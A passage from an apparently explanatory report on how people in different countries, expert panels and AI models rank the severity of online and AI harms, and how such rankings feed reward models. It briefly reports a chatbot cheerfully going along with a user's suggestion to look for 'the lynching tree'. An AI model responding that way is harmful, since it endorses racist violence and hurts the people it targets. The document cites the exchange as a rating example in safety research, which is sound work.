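| Topic | All participants | Ranked highest in | Ranked lowest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as children | 10 | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm, including fraud and privacy violations | 15.5 | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
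| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | Indonesia (23.5) | Vietnam (40.5) |
| Violence | 31 | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 31.5 | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Other harm to people or property, such as theft | 43 | Vietnam (32) | United States (46.5) |
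| Spam and platform abuse | 60.5 | Indonesia, Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt, Turkey (61.5) |

The rankings from Egypt and Vietnam have the lowest correlation, partly because Egyptians ranked sexual content well above regulated goods such as drugs, and Vietnamese participants did the reverse. Kuwaitis differed from Americans and Indians over offences against morals in much the same way.

Financial harm ranks above violence in all eight countries, apparently the reverse of the order in the crime surveys. The "violence" category here includes posts that show mutilated bodies, so participants were judging pictures of injuries rather than the injuries themselves. A scam post, however, can cause its readers to lose money. A developer who copied the order of harms from a crime survey could therefore give the wrong priority to a chatbot's violent descriptions.

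Countries agreed most about the items at the top and bottom of the list. Engagement abuse, which mostly means clickbait, came last in six countries and second to last in the other two. Mass-scale harms took most of the top six places in every country. Ranks varied far more for items in the middle, and most for selling marijuana.

Some of this pattern follows from how average ranks work. An item can have an average rank near 1 only if nearly every country puts it near the top, but an item that averages 33rd could be 33rd everywhere, or first in half the countries and 65th in the rest. The pattern still shows real agreement, because if countries ranked content independently, hardly any item would average near the top or bottom.

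Eighteen items, including voter fraud, firearm sales, promoting eating disorders and sexually explicit language, ranked at least 33 places higher in one country than in another. That gap is half the length of the list, so at least one country placed each of these items in the top half while another placed it in the bottom half.

"Minor sexualization" and depictions of self-injury moved the most in the rankings, by 45 places each. Vietnamese and Indonesian participants ranked minor sexualization and child nudity lower than other participants did, even though harms to vulnerable groups rank high overall. People can broadly agree that harming children is very serious and still rank specific kinds of content involving children differently.

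Jiang and colleagues warn against using cultural stereotypes to explain such results, since the survey never asked people for their reasons. They also note that the items came from the rules of American platforms. A Vietnamese translation of a rule may not give readers the same idea of what breaks it. Someone who knows little about anorexia may see a picture that promotes it as just a picture of a thin person.

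### Open-ended sums and a five-point scale

The gap between items' scores depended heavily on the type of scale. Americans rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as high as engagement abuse when they named sums of money, but only 1.88 times as high on the five-point scale.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed scale's upper limit made the differences between items look smaller, as it did in the crime surveys. On a scale from 1 to 5, no item can score more than five times as high as another.

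But the two ratios are not directly comparable. One scale measured money and the other feelings, and a person can find a post only slightly upsetting but still want a heavy fine. The zero points also differ. On the five-point scale, child exploitation imagery averaged 4.68 and engagement abuse 2.48. If "not at all upsetting" had counted as 0 instead of 1, the averages would have been 3.68 and 1.48, and the ratio about 2.5. The money scores were rescaled in a similar way, by subtracting each person's lowest answer, which pushed the mildest items towards zero and made the ratio larger.

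Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such scores to calculate how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery. That calculation doesn't work if the scores have lost their original ratios. The American trial of 1977 was a cleaner comparison because it asked about seriousness with both scales and assigned people to them at random. In that trial, the fixed scale compressed the differences much less.

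Within each country, the money scores rose faster and faster towards the top of the list. Jiang and colleagues fitted the curve

severity = A × e^(kx)

where x is an item's place counted from the bottom, and A and k are constants for each country. The growth rate k ran from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam, so each step up the list added between 1.5% and 3.1% to the score. On the five-point scale the scores rose almost in a straight line.

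The curve fits most of the list well but understates the extremes. For the United States, it predicts that the top item will score 6.6 times as high as the bottom one, less than half the observed ratio between child exploitation imagery and engagement abuse.

Steep growth would matter for setting severity weights, but it is not evidence that countries rank harms alike. The curve describes only the spacing between places on the list, not which harms occupy them, so two countries could have identical curves and opposite rankings.

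### How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

A different 200 Egyptians would have produced a slightly different ranking. In Baltimore, the expected correlation between two groups of 100 people was 0.98. It is probably lower here, because sums of money vary more than ratings on a nine-point scale and each person's rescaled answers depend on which items they saw.

Individuals gave very different answers. Child exploitation imagery averaged 47% of the maximum score in the United States, so in at least 53% of the answers about it, the person had named a larger sum for something else.

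Researchers could measure the noise by randomly splitting one country's sample in half, ranking the 66 items separately in each half, and correlating the two rankings. They would repeat this many times and average the correlations, because any single split could give an unusually high or low one. People in both halves come from the same country and read the same translation, so the two rankings would differ only by chance.

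Each half is noisier than the full sample, but the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at r, two full-sized samples should correlate at

2r / (1 + r)

For example, a correlation of 0.80 between two halves of a sample implies a correlation of 0.89 between full samples. If two countries' rankings correlate well below 0.89, the shortfall reflects something other than chance, such as different views or a poor translation.

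Jiang and colleagues report no test of this kind, but they published participants' individual answers, so anyone could run it. Their results do put a rough limit on the noise. Noise usually lowers correlations, yet India and the Philippines still correlated at 0.89. Two samples from one country should therefore correlate at about 0.89 or higher, even if people in India and the Philippines hold identical views.

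If the noise is as large as this limit allows, and equally large in every country, the estimated correlation between Egypt and Vietnam without noise is 0.71 (the observed 0.63 divided by 0.89). The share of reversed pairs would fall only from 27% to 24%, so chance explains little of the disagreement between these two countries. The estimate of 0.71 could be too low if the Egyptian and Vietnamese samples were noisier than the others. The highest of the 28 correlations may also be high partly by chance, in which case the noise could be larger than the limit.

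The ranks of individual items are less reliable. With this much noise, an item's rank in one country would typically be off by about six places. The gap between its highest and lowest ranks would average about 18 places even if all eight countries held the same views. Noise alone could hardly explain the 45-place gap for minor sexualization, but it could have pushed some of the 18 items past the 33-place mark.

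Jiang and colleagues also sorted the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. They suggest that platforms could moderate content by groups of countries. But the best solution had a silhouette coefficient of 0.13. This coefficient measures how much closer countries are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, and it runs from -1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning that the clusters hardly separate.

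The score is so low because countries in different clusters can correlate as strongly as countries in the same cluster. India and Egypt, which are in different clusters, correlate at 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.81 for Vietnam and Indonesia, which share one. A developer who trained one reward model per cluster would be relying on groupings that could easily change with another sample.

### Harassment and hateful posts

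Two smaller sets of harms show patterns that a 66-item ranking can hide. Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands, which they counted as a 14th country, for *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023). Participants imagined being the target of four kinds of harassment. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they would be for their psychological wellbeing, personal safety and family's reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment.

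Sharing sexual photos without permission had the highest average across these questions, at 4.20, followed by malicious rumours (3.42), malicious messages from fake accounts (3.20) and insults (2.93). The University of Michigan's summary of the study, *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), reports that every country put the sexual photos first, so the countries agree on the order of three of the six possible pairs. This item is also easy to agree on, partly because one of the four questions asks directly about sexual harassment.

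The countries differed much more in their overall scores. The average for all four kinds of harassment was 3.98 in Colombia and 2.79 in the United States. Women gave higher ratings than men throughout, but country mattered more. American women averaged 2.99, lower than the 3.47 average for men in China.

The researchers link some of these differences to the importance of family reputation, particularly for women in places where relatives may punish them for being shamed online. But part of the gap could arise because Indians tend to give higher scores in general. Indians scored harm to reputation at 4.09 and physical harm at 4.01, while Americans scored them at 2.73 and 2.69. The gap was nearly the same for both harms, but it should have been much wider for reputation if that were Indians' main worry.

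Schoenebeck and colleagues advise caution in comparing particular countries. They recruited Americans through a different company from the one they used in most other countries, and found the Caribbean and Mongolian participants by word of mouth. The median age was 44 in the United States and 21 in Mongolia.

In a smaller experiment, average ratings from two countries put the same two types of post in opposite orders. In March 2020, Weber, Laban and colleagues, in *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments*, showed 304 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal five social media posts each. Some saw posts that attacked immigrants or incited violence against them. Others saw posts full of swearing and insults that did not target a vulnerable group. The table gives the average hatefulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

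| Country | Attacks on immigrants | Swearing and insults |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Netherlands | 3.82 | 4.35 |

The Portuguese rated the attacks at 4.48 and showed no significant difference between the two types of post. The reversal between Americans and the Dutch is too large to attribute to chance, even though only 93 Dutch people took part. The gap between the two types of post differs by 0.97 points between those two countries, about three and a half times the standard error of that difference.

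The two countries rated the attacks on immigrants similarly, so the reversal comes mainly from the swearing. The Dutch may consider swearing more hateful, or the translated swearing may have been harsher than the original, since swear words rarely have exact equivalents in another language. The posts about immigrants also differed, with the American version attacking Mexicans and the Dutch one attacking refugees. Hatefulness also differs from severity, since people can consider an angry rant about politicians hateful without believing that it does much harm.

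### Severity or attitudes to free speech?

A fine is an imperfect measure of severity because some people object to punishing speech even when they think it does harm. More recent research shows how much this objection varies between countries. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post modelled on an example of hate speech in X's rules. The post called for the punishment of "filthy animals". Support for removing it or suspending the account ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

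Before seeing the post, participants placed themselves on a scale from valuing free speech most to valuing protection from harm most. In the United States and Sweden, support for removal or suspension was 30 percentage points higher near the protective end than near the free-speech end. In Slovakia the gap was 11 points. Americans may therefore want less done about a hateful post without considering it less severe.

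Jiang and colleagues' rescaling removes a person's general reluctance to fine anyone, but not a reluctance to fine speech in particular. As a result, someone who would fine fraud heavily but hate speech lightly on principle gets the same ranking as someone who considers hate speech less severe.

Theocharis and colleagues also varied whom the post attacked. This made little difference across all ten countries, with 69% favouring removal or suspension when the post attacked someone for their gender, 72% for their sexual orientation and 74% for their ethnicity or skin colour. In the United States, the figure was 48% for gender and about 60% for each of the other two, a difference that a single "hate speech" category would hide.

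In the same survey, run in late 2024, 86% of Germans and 63% of Americans wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025).

For AI outputs, the difference between the two countries is reversed. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Americans supported moderating AI outputs for safety more than Germans did, and the gap was about three times as large for accuracy. The study links this to Americans' greater exposure to AI. People may also worry less about free speech when a chatbot is restricted than when a person is.

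These results measure support for moderation rather than severity, but they are a reason not to assume that people judge a chatbot's answer as they would the same words in a post. A developer could ask an AI model to judge outputs as people from another country would, but would still need real ratings of AI outputs from that country to check the model's judgments.

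## Do people and AI models agree on how severe an AI harm is?

People agree fairly well about which AI harms are trivial and which are grave, but much less about the ones in between. AI models can agree with each other very closely, and some benchmarks already use models' severity scores in place of people's. But researchers have so far checked those scores against people's judgments only in small or coarse tests.

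### A hundred people rate 150 requests

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. Raters imagined that the assistant gave a helpful, accurate answer, and scored the harm from 0 to 100. The example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of a 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders. Because everyone rated every request, two requests could not swap places in the ranking just because different people had rated them. That may have happened in the American national survey of 1977.

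To get many borderline cases, the researchers had an AI model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing requests, from level 0 (harmless) to level 1 (clearly harmful). One series starts with the legal steps for buying a gun, reaches untraceable private sales at level 0.5, and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling guns. An algorithm then picked 150 versions, with a target of nearly two-thirds at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

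Raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive requests asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which either a nursing student or someone at risk might ask. Part of this peak in disagreement comes from the scale itself, which limits how much ratings can vary near its ends. If a request averages 5 out of 100, the standard deviation of its ratings can be at most about 22 points, because no rating can go below 0. At an average of 50, it can be as high as 50.

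Li and colleagues then fitted equations to see what predicted the ratings.

| Predictors | Variation explained | Could they put two raters' lists in different orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the request | 27% | No, they apply to all raters alike |
| Raters' traits | 2% | No |
| Raters' traits and combinations of those traits | 7% | No |

The 27% reflects a tendency that raters share: they scored requests involving harm to children, self-harm and crime higher than requests involving psychological or social harm. An equation based on a language model's internal representation of each request explained 39%, so the list of features leaves out some of the differences between requests.

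The 2% and 7% figures don't measure whether raters put the requests in the same order of severity. A rater's age, education and politics are the same for all 150 requests, so these traits can only raise or lower all of that person's ratings together. For example, people who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

Traits change the order only if they affect some requests more than others. Li and colleagues also tested for this and found statistically significant but tiny effects. Politics, for instance, affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. But if two raters were two standard deviations apart in politics, and two requests were one standard deviation apart in how much they involve harm to children, the raters would differ by only about 0.06 standard deviations in how far apart they scored the requests, which is too little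 to reverse many pairs.

People may still rank the requests differently for reasons unrelated to the traits in the questionnaire. Most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained, and it mixes these differences in ranking with differences in general strictness and careless answers. Separating them would require repeat ratings, which are as scarce in research on AI harm as in research on crime.

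### Does a higher score mean a worse image?

A developer who trains on severity scores assumes that an output scored 4 is worse than one scored 3, whoever gave the scores. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this assumption with ratings of AI-generated images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had collected the ratings for DIVE, the dataset described in *Whose View of Safety?*. The raters were 637 people in the United States and Britain, with similar numbers from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person scored about 50 of the 1,000 images from 0 to 4, and saw the prompt that had produced each image.

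Nobody can observe an image's true severity, so *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared each group's scores with a reference. One reference came from trained experts, who followed written guidelines to mark each image safe or unsafe. Two measures show how well a group's scores track the reference. In this invented example, two groups score the same 48 images, half of which the experts call unsafe.

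| Score | Group A: unsafe images | Share unsafe | Group B: unsafe images | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| 1 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The "weighted recall area" is the chance that a group scores an unsafe image higher than a safe one. Pairing each of the 24 unsafe images with each of the 24 safe images gives 576 pairs. Group A scores the unsafe image higher in 429 of them and group B in 430, so both groups get about 0.75.

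The "monotonic precision area" measures whether the share of unsafe images keeps rising with the score. It compares each score with every lower score, subtracting the highest share of unsafe images found at or below the lower score from the share at the higher one. It then adds up the differences and divides by 6, the largest possible total on this scale. In group B, the share is 67 percentage points higher at each score from 1 to 4 than at 0, but it doesn't rise between 1 and 4, so the result is (4 × 0.67)/6, or 0.44. Group A gets 0.64. Both groups can tell safe images from unsafe ones, but only group A's images are more likely to be unsafe at a score of 4 than at a score of 1.

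With the experts as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest precision areas, although their recall areas were similar to other groups'. They resembled group B. When Mishra and colleagues instead compared each group with the rest of the crowd, Black groups had the lowest precision and recall areas.

A low result therefore shows only how far a group's ratings are from the reference, not that its members are poor raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not see severity as historically marginalised groups do, while the experts' guidelines may cover harms to those groups more fully. A developer who dropped the lowest-scoring raters would lose different people depending on which reference they used, and the researchers warn against using the measures to exclude anyone.

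The results also varied by type of harm. With the experts as the reference, the precision area for sexual images was 0.34 for the Latinx group and 0.45 for the white group. For images showing bias, such as racial stereotypes, the Latinx and Black groups agreed most closely with the experts.

Ordinary rank correlations would have missed much of this, because Kendall's tau tracked the recall area but barely reflected the precision area. But a low precision area doesn't prove that a group has a different order. Group B's share of unsafe images never falls as its scores rise, so its scores above 1 are uninformative but not reversed. A group can also get a low precision area by avoiding part of the scale.

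The references are also an imperfect measure of severity. The experts only marked images safe or unsafe, so the test treats an image as more severe if an expert is more likely to call it unsafe. Five experts may all agree that mild nudity breaks a rule but split over an ambiguous scene of torture. The test would then rank the nudity as more severe because it is the clearer violation, even if the torture is the worse harm.

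### Stricter raters and different orders

The image ratings vary widely in strictness. The table gives average scores for how harmful people personally found the images and how harmful they thought others would find them.

| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
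| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gap between Black and white raters is 0.43 points when they rate harm to themselves and about half as large, 0.20 points, when they rate harm to others. If the only question on a rating form is "how harmful is this?", raters have to choose whether to rate harm to themselves or to others.

The images that each group would flag as unsafe give a clue to whether men and women also rank images differently, which averages cannot show. If women are only stricter, they should flag every image men flag and some others, but if the two groups' rankings differ, each should flag some images that the other passes.

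Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to this test. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and flagged the image if the average passed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that only one side flagged in at least half of the runs. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type (biased, violent and sexually explicit) that men did not, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Women and men seem to rank the images in the same order, with women rating more strictly.

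The pattern was less even across ethnic groups. Out of 450 images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 for bias that other raters did not. South Asian raters also flagged additional images for violence and explicit content, and Black raters flagged additional images for violence. If these groups were only stricter in general, they should have flagged more images for every type of harm, so some of them may rank bias higher relative to other harms. But bias was also the largest category, and more of its images may have been close to the threshold for flagging, which could explain the extra flags. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, too few to compare the groups' rankings image by image.

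Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Rastogi and colleagues found a reliability of 0.24 across all raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Black raters had the most distinctive views of any ethnic group, but even they agreed with each other only slightly more (0.26) than with everyone else (0.23). The researchers had favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about, which probably lowered all three figures.

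A larger international study also found that individuals differ far more than countries do. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media comments, all in English. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. In this kind of analysis, the individual share mostly reflects how high each person scores overall, so one rater's 3 can't safely be compared with another's 2. It doesn't show whether the two raters would rank the comments differently.

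A single example can suggest that groups rank harms in different orders. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Among American raters, 70% of Black people and 36% of white people called the exchange unsafe. That gap is much wider than would normally result from one group being stricter overall. But only 23 Black and 25 white people rated the conversation, and the researchers chose it to illustrate disagreement, so it may exaggerate the typical difference.

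Raters may also disagree because they see different things in the same image. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments from the image raters. One image came from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. Some raters saw a man covered in blood, and another pointed out that the prompt was for paint. Other raters gave distorted faces or poor image quality as a reason for finding a picture harmful. A severity score can therefore reflect what a rater thinks the image shows, or how well the model drew it, as well as how bad the rater thinks the harm is.

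### Experts rank the largest risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths). The table shows the five risks with the highest average ratings, assuming that nobody takes extra precautions.

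| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top five are practically tied on average severity. They are further apart on the chance of a catastrophe, but the margins of error are wide, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 22% for competition. The order also differs between the two columns, with competition tied for first on average severity but fourth on the chance of a catastrophe.

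The order also depends on what experts assume about precautions. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, the average severity of every risk fell by at least 0.36 points, about seven times the gap between first and fifth place. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm and the 11% for inequality and unemployment.

Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so differences in severity between risks may partly reflect differences between raters. All the experts also chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity.

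The experts in the survey were predicting how whole categories of risk would affect society, which mixes severity with likelihood, so their forecasts don't show how they would grade chatbot answers. The survey is still a reason not to treat an expert panel's list as a precise ranking, particularly near the top, where most readers will look.

### AI models as raters

AI models can score thousands of harms at little cost, and their scores can look much more stable than people's. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to score the severity of 41 household hazards that a robot might cause, such as wiping a hot stove burner, from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.94, which implies that the models ordered about 11% of the 820 pairs of hazards differently.

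The researchers averaged the models' scores and sorted the hazards into four levels from low to severe. To check the result, they had three judges from their own organisation compare 30 pairs of hazards. The majority agreed with the models' order in 28 pairs (93.3%).

This check is easier than it sounds because the two hazards in every pair came from different levels. It shows that people and models broadly agree on which hazards belong near the top and which near the bottom, but it doesn't test the order within a level, where people disagree most. The sample is also small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%.

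A third model, GPT-5.2, compared every pair of hazards from different levels and agreed with the order in 84% of them. Even a coarse ranking can therefore change somewhat with the choice of model or how the question is asked. When models do agree, they may be repeating the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text.

Household hazards are also a favourable case for agreement, because most of them involve physical injury or damage. Li and colleagues used 150 requests written by an AI model, which had also given each request a harm level. The rank correlation between those levels and people's average ratings was only 0.59. The model had set the levels separately for each topic, so a 0.5 for guns and a 0.5 for fake reviews were not meant to indicate equal harm. A developer who reused such levels as a single severity scale would be comparing harms across topics, which the model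 had not done.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to predict people's ratings without seeing any examples. Its predictions were off by an average of 26 points out of 100, compared with 39 for random guesses. People disagreed with each other, so no single set of scores could match everyone's. Models given a person's earlier ratings came closer. WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful requests, was off by 36 points, barely better than guessing. These errors reflect differences in how strictly people and models rate requests as well as in how they order them, so a model could have a large error and still rank the requests well.

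Some benchmarks use one model's severity scores without comparing them with human ratings. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to 3,801 harmful combinations of text and images. Four people checked the type of risk and how well each item disguised its purpose, but the severity scores came from GPT-4o. It scored only some versions of each request, and those scores were reused for the other versions. This makes the scores consistent, but a single misjudgment by GPT-4o affects every version of the request.

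### Models that play people from other regions

If models can imitate different groups, a developer might learn how severity rankings vary without recruiting raters in every country. For *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) had one AI model judge descriptions of images, both without a character and while playing each of six cultural anthropologists from different regions. Most of the 13,357 descriptions looked harmless but contained a gesture, symbol or practice that is offensive in one region.

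For these descriptions, the model's scores were 0.82 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 when it had no character than when it played one from the relevant region. For 2,648 descriptions whose harm anyone could recognise, the scores were similar. This shows developers that a model used as a general-purpose judge can miss harms that it detects when given a regional role.

But it is weak evidence about the views of people in those regions. An anthropologist who studies a region's history and politics is not a typical resident, and all six characters are the same model with different instructions. The gap also depends on those instructions, since it shrank when the researchers told all the judges to look for cultural meaning. The model could apparently interpret many of the symbols but did not always do so. Jang and colleagues call the judges a measurement instrument rather than a source of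 truth.

Native speakers checked whether each item was harmful in their region, but they did not check the severity scores. Their answers therefore don't show whether people there consider an offensive symbol worse than fraud or a threat.

The same study includes a smaller comparison of average harm scores for six categories from an existing benchmark. It suggests that playing any character may matter more than the character's region.

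| Category | South Asia | North America | East Asia | No character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 8.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fraud | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Physical harm | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Legal advice | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Health advice | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Government decisions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The three characters put the six categories in the same order. The judge without a character reversed three of the 15 pairs, ranking health advice above legal advice and both above physical harm. If the characters captured real cultural differences in severity, we might expect some reversals between regions. But six broad categories may be too few to reveal them, and none concerns religion or sex, on which countries differ most.

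Rastogi and colleagues compared this kind of role-play with real people's ratings, using a small version of Google's Gemma model to score their images. When the model had no information about the raters, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.02 with theirs, so agreement was close to chance. When it was told to answer as a member of the rater's demographic group, tau rose to 0.23, but it still ordered about 38% of pairs the opposite way from people, ignoring ties.

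The improvement was similar for every group. The model may have learned something about each group's views, or the extra instructions may simply have made it better at the task. To find out, researchers could ask the model to rate as a Black woman, then check whether its scores match Black women's ratings better than white men's. Larger models would probably do better overall, but they would need the same check.

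### How the pattern compares with crime

The best equation based on the 150 requests alone explained 39% of the variation in individuals' ratings. If that is roughly the part that all raters share, two people's ratings should correlate at about 0.4, and the two would put about 37% of pairs of requests in opposite orders. By comparison, for two Baltimore residents rating crimes in the 1970s, the correlation was 0.311, and 40% of pairs were in opposite orders.

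The similarity is evidence against the idea that people agree about crimes mainly because they know the usual punishments. No law ranks chatbot outputs, yet raters agreed about them roughly as much as people agree about crimes, or slightly more, even though the researchers filled the list with borderline requests. The similarity doesn't rule the idea out, because many of the requests involved crimes such as gun trafficking, and raters also had two examples to anchor the scale.

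Disagreement in the crime surveys and the AI studies also centers on similar types of harm. Groups in Baltimore differed more over drugs and prostitution than over violence. In the AI studies, groups differ over stereotypes, racist references and local symbols, where the harm depends on what the content means to the viewer. Models' ratings resemble the crime surveys' group averages more than individual respondents' ratings. The correlation between Claude and DeepSeek is 0.94, close to the 0.897 between Baltimore's two racial groups, perhaps because a model learns from many people's writing.

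Safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per output, according to Rastogi and colleagues. Most crime surveys used far more. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, the average ratings of two five-person panels would correlate at about 0.77. The panels would still order roughly 22% of pairs of outputs differently, even if both came from the same population.

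## How does a severity ranking enter a reward model?

A panel's severity judgments affect a chatbot only through the reward model that developers train on them, and the reward model does not always keep the panel's ranking. Some safety data contains no information about severity. Other data consists of choices between pairs of answers, or scores from an automated grader. When raters disagree, the standard training formula combines their views and can rank two harms in the opposite order from most raters.

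### Labels, levels and penalties

The simplest safety data only separates safe answers from unsafe ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts. Each answer was labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so a slur and a working bomb recipe could get the same label. The reward model may still score them differently, but as with the experts' safe-or-unsafe labels for images, the difference may reflect how clear the violation is rather than how severe the harm is.

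*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts harmful answers into three levels. Minor harm breaks no law, and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm needs action by a government or professionals. Severe harm affects groups rather than individuals, and recovery takes national or international resources.

These definitions determine much of the ranking before any rater sees an answer. Violence that kills one person and hacking a small business's servers are both classed as moderate. People in the crime surveys, who put killing at or near the top, probably wouldn't call these equally severe. The definitions also have no severe level for copyright violations and no minor level for human trafficking.

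For reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues trained a "cost model", whose score is meant to rise with harm. It learned from labels of whether each answer is harmful and which of two answers to the same prompt is worse. The three severity levels are not part of the formula that trains the reward signal. Ji and colleagues used them to generate prompts of varying severity and to train a separate filter that predicts a conversation's level. The filter was 85% accurate overall but caught only 47% of minor harms.

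Raters could use the severity levels as a guide when comparing answers, but they had to choose the worse answer even when both had the same level. They also saw labels and explanations suggested by GPT-4. The rankings therefore partly reflect GPT-4's labels and explanations, and raters may have agreed more often because they saw the same suggestions.

OpenAI's safe-completion method, which it used for GPT-5, has two measures of severity, and only one affects training. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, one reward model gives each answer a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

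r = h × s

An answer that follows the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a "severe or definitive" violation gets 0, and a borderline or mild violation gets a score in between. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Partial answer with no violation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

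The mild violation earns slightly more than the safe answer. If its safety score were 0.6 instead of 0.7, its reward would be 0.54, less than the safe answer's. Small differences in how the model scores mild violations can therefore change what the chatbot learns to do.

At the other end of the scale, every severe violation earns 0, so the reward does not distinguish bad answers from catastrophic ones, and how people rank the gravest harms does not affect it. The ranking matters only among borderline cases, where people disagree most. Each safety category also has its own policy, so a 0.5 for sexual content may not represent the same amount of harm as a 0.5 for fraud.

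The other measure is a four-level grade (negligible, low, moderate or high) that OpenAI used only to evaluate finished models. An AI grader assigned the grade without seeing the content policy. GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts were graded moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the earlier model o3.

This grade mixes severity with likelihood, so the improvement could mean that the possible harms were less severe, less likely, or both. The levels also overlap in Yuan and colleagues' summary, because a harm is negligible if it is extremely unlikely and high if its worst case is very severe. Pathogen-making instructions that almost nobody could follow would fit both descriptions.

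### Learning from comparisons

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters' choices depend on the difference between two items' scores. If x is an answer's severity score, the formula is

chance that a rater calls A worse than B = 1 / (1 + e^(-(x_A - x_B)))

Reward models normally score how good an answer is rather than how bad, which only reverses the sign.

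Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a message to pensioners. Answer A is a complete scam script and answer B is a pushy sales pitch. If the model scores A at 3 and B at 1, the difference of 2 gives a predicted 88% chance that a rater calls the script worse.

Training compares the model's predictions with raters' choices. The loss for each comparison is -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a much larger loss than an uncertain wrong one.

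| Script's score minus pitch's score | Chance that the script is called worse | Loss if the rater picks the script | Loss if the rater picks the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
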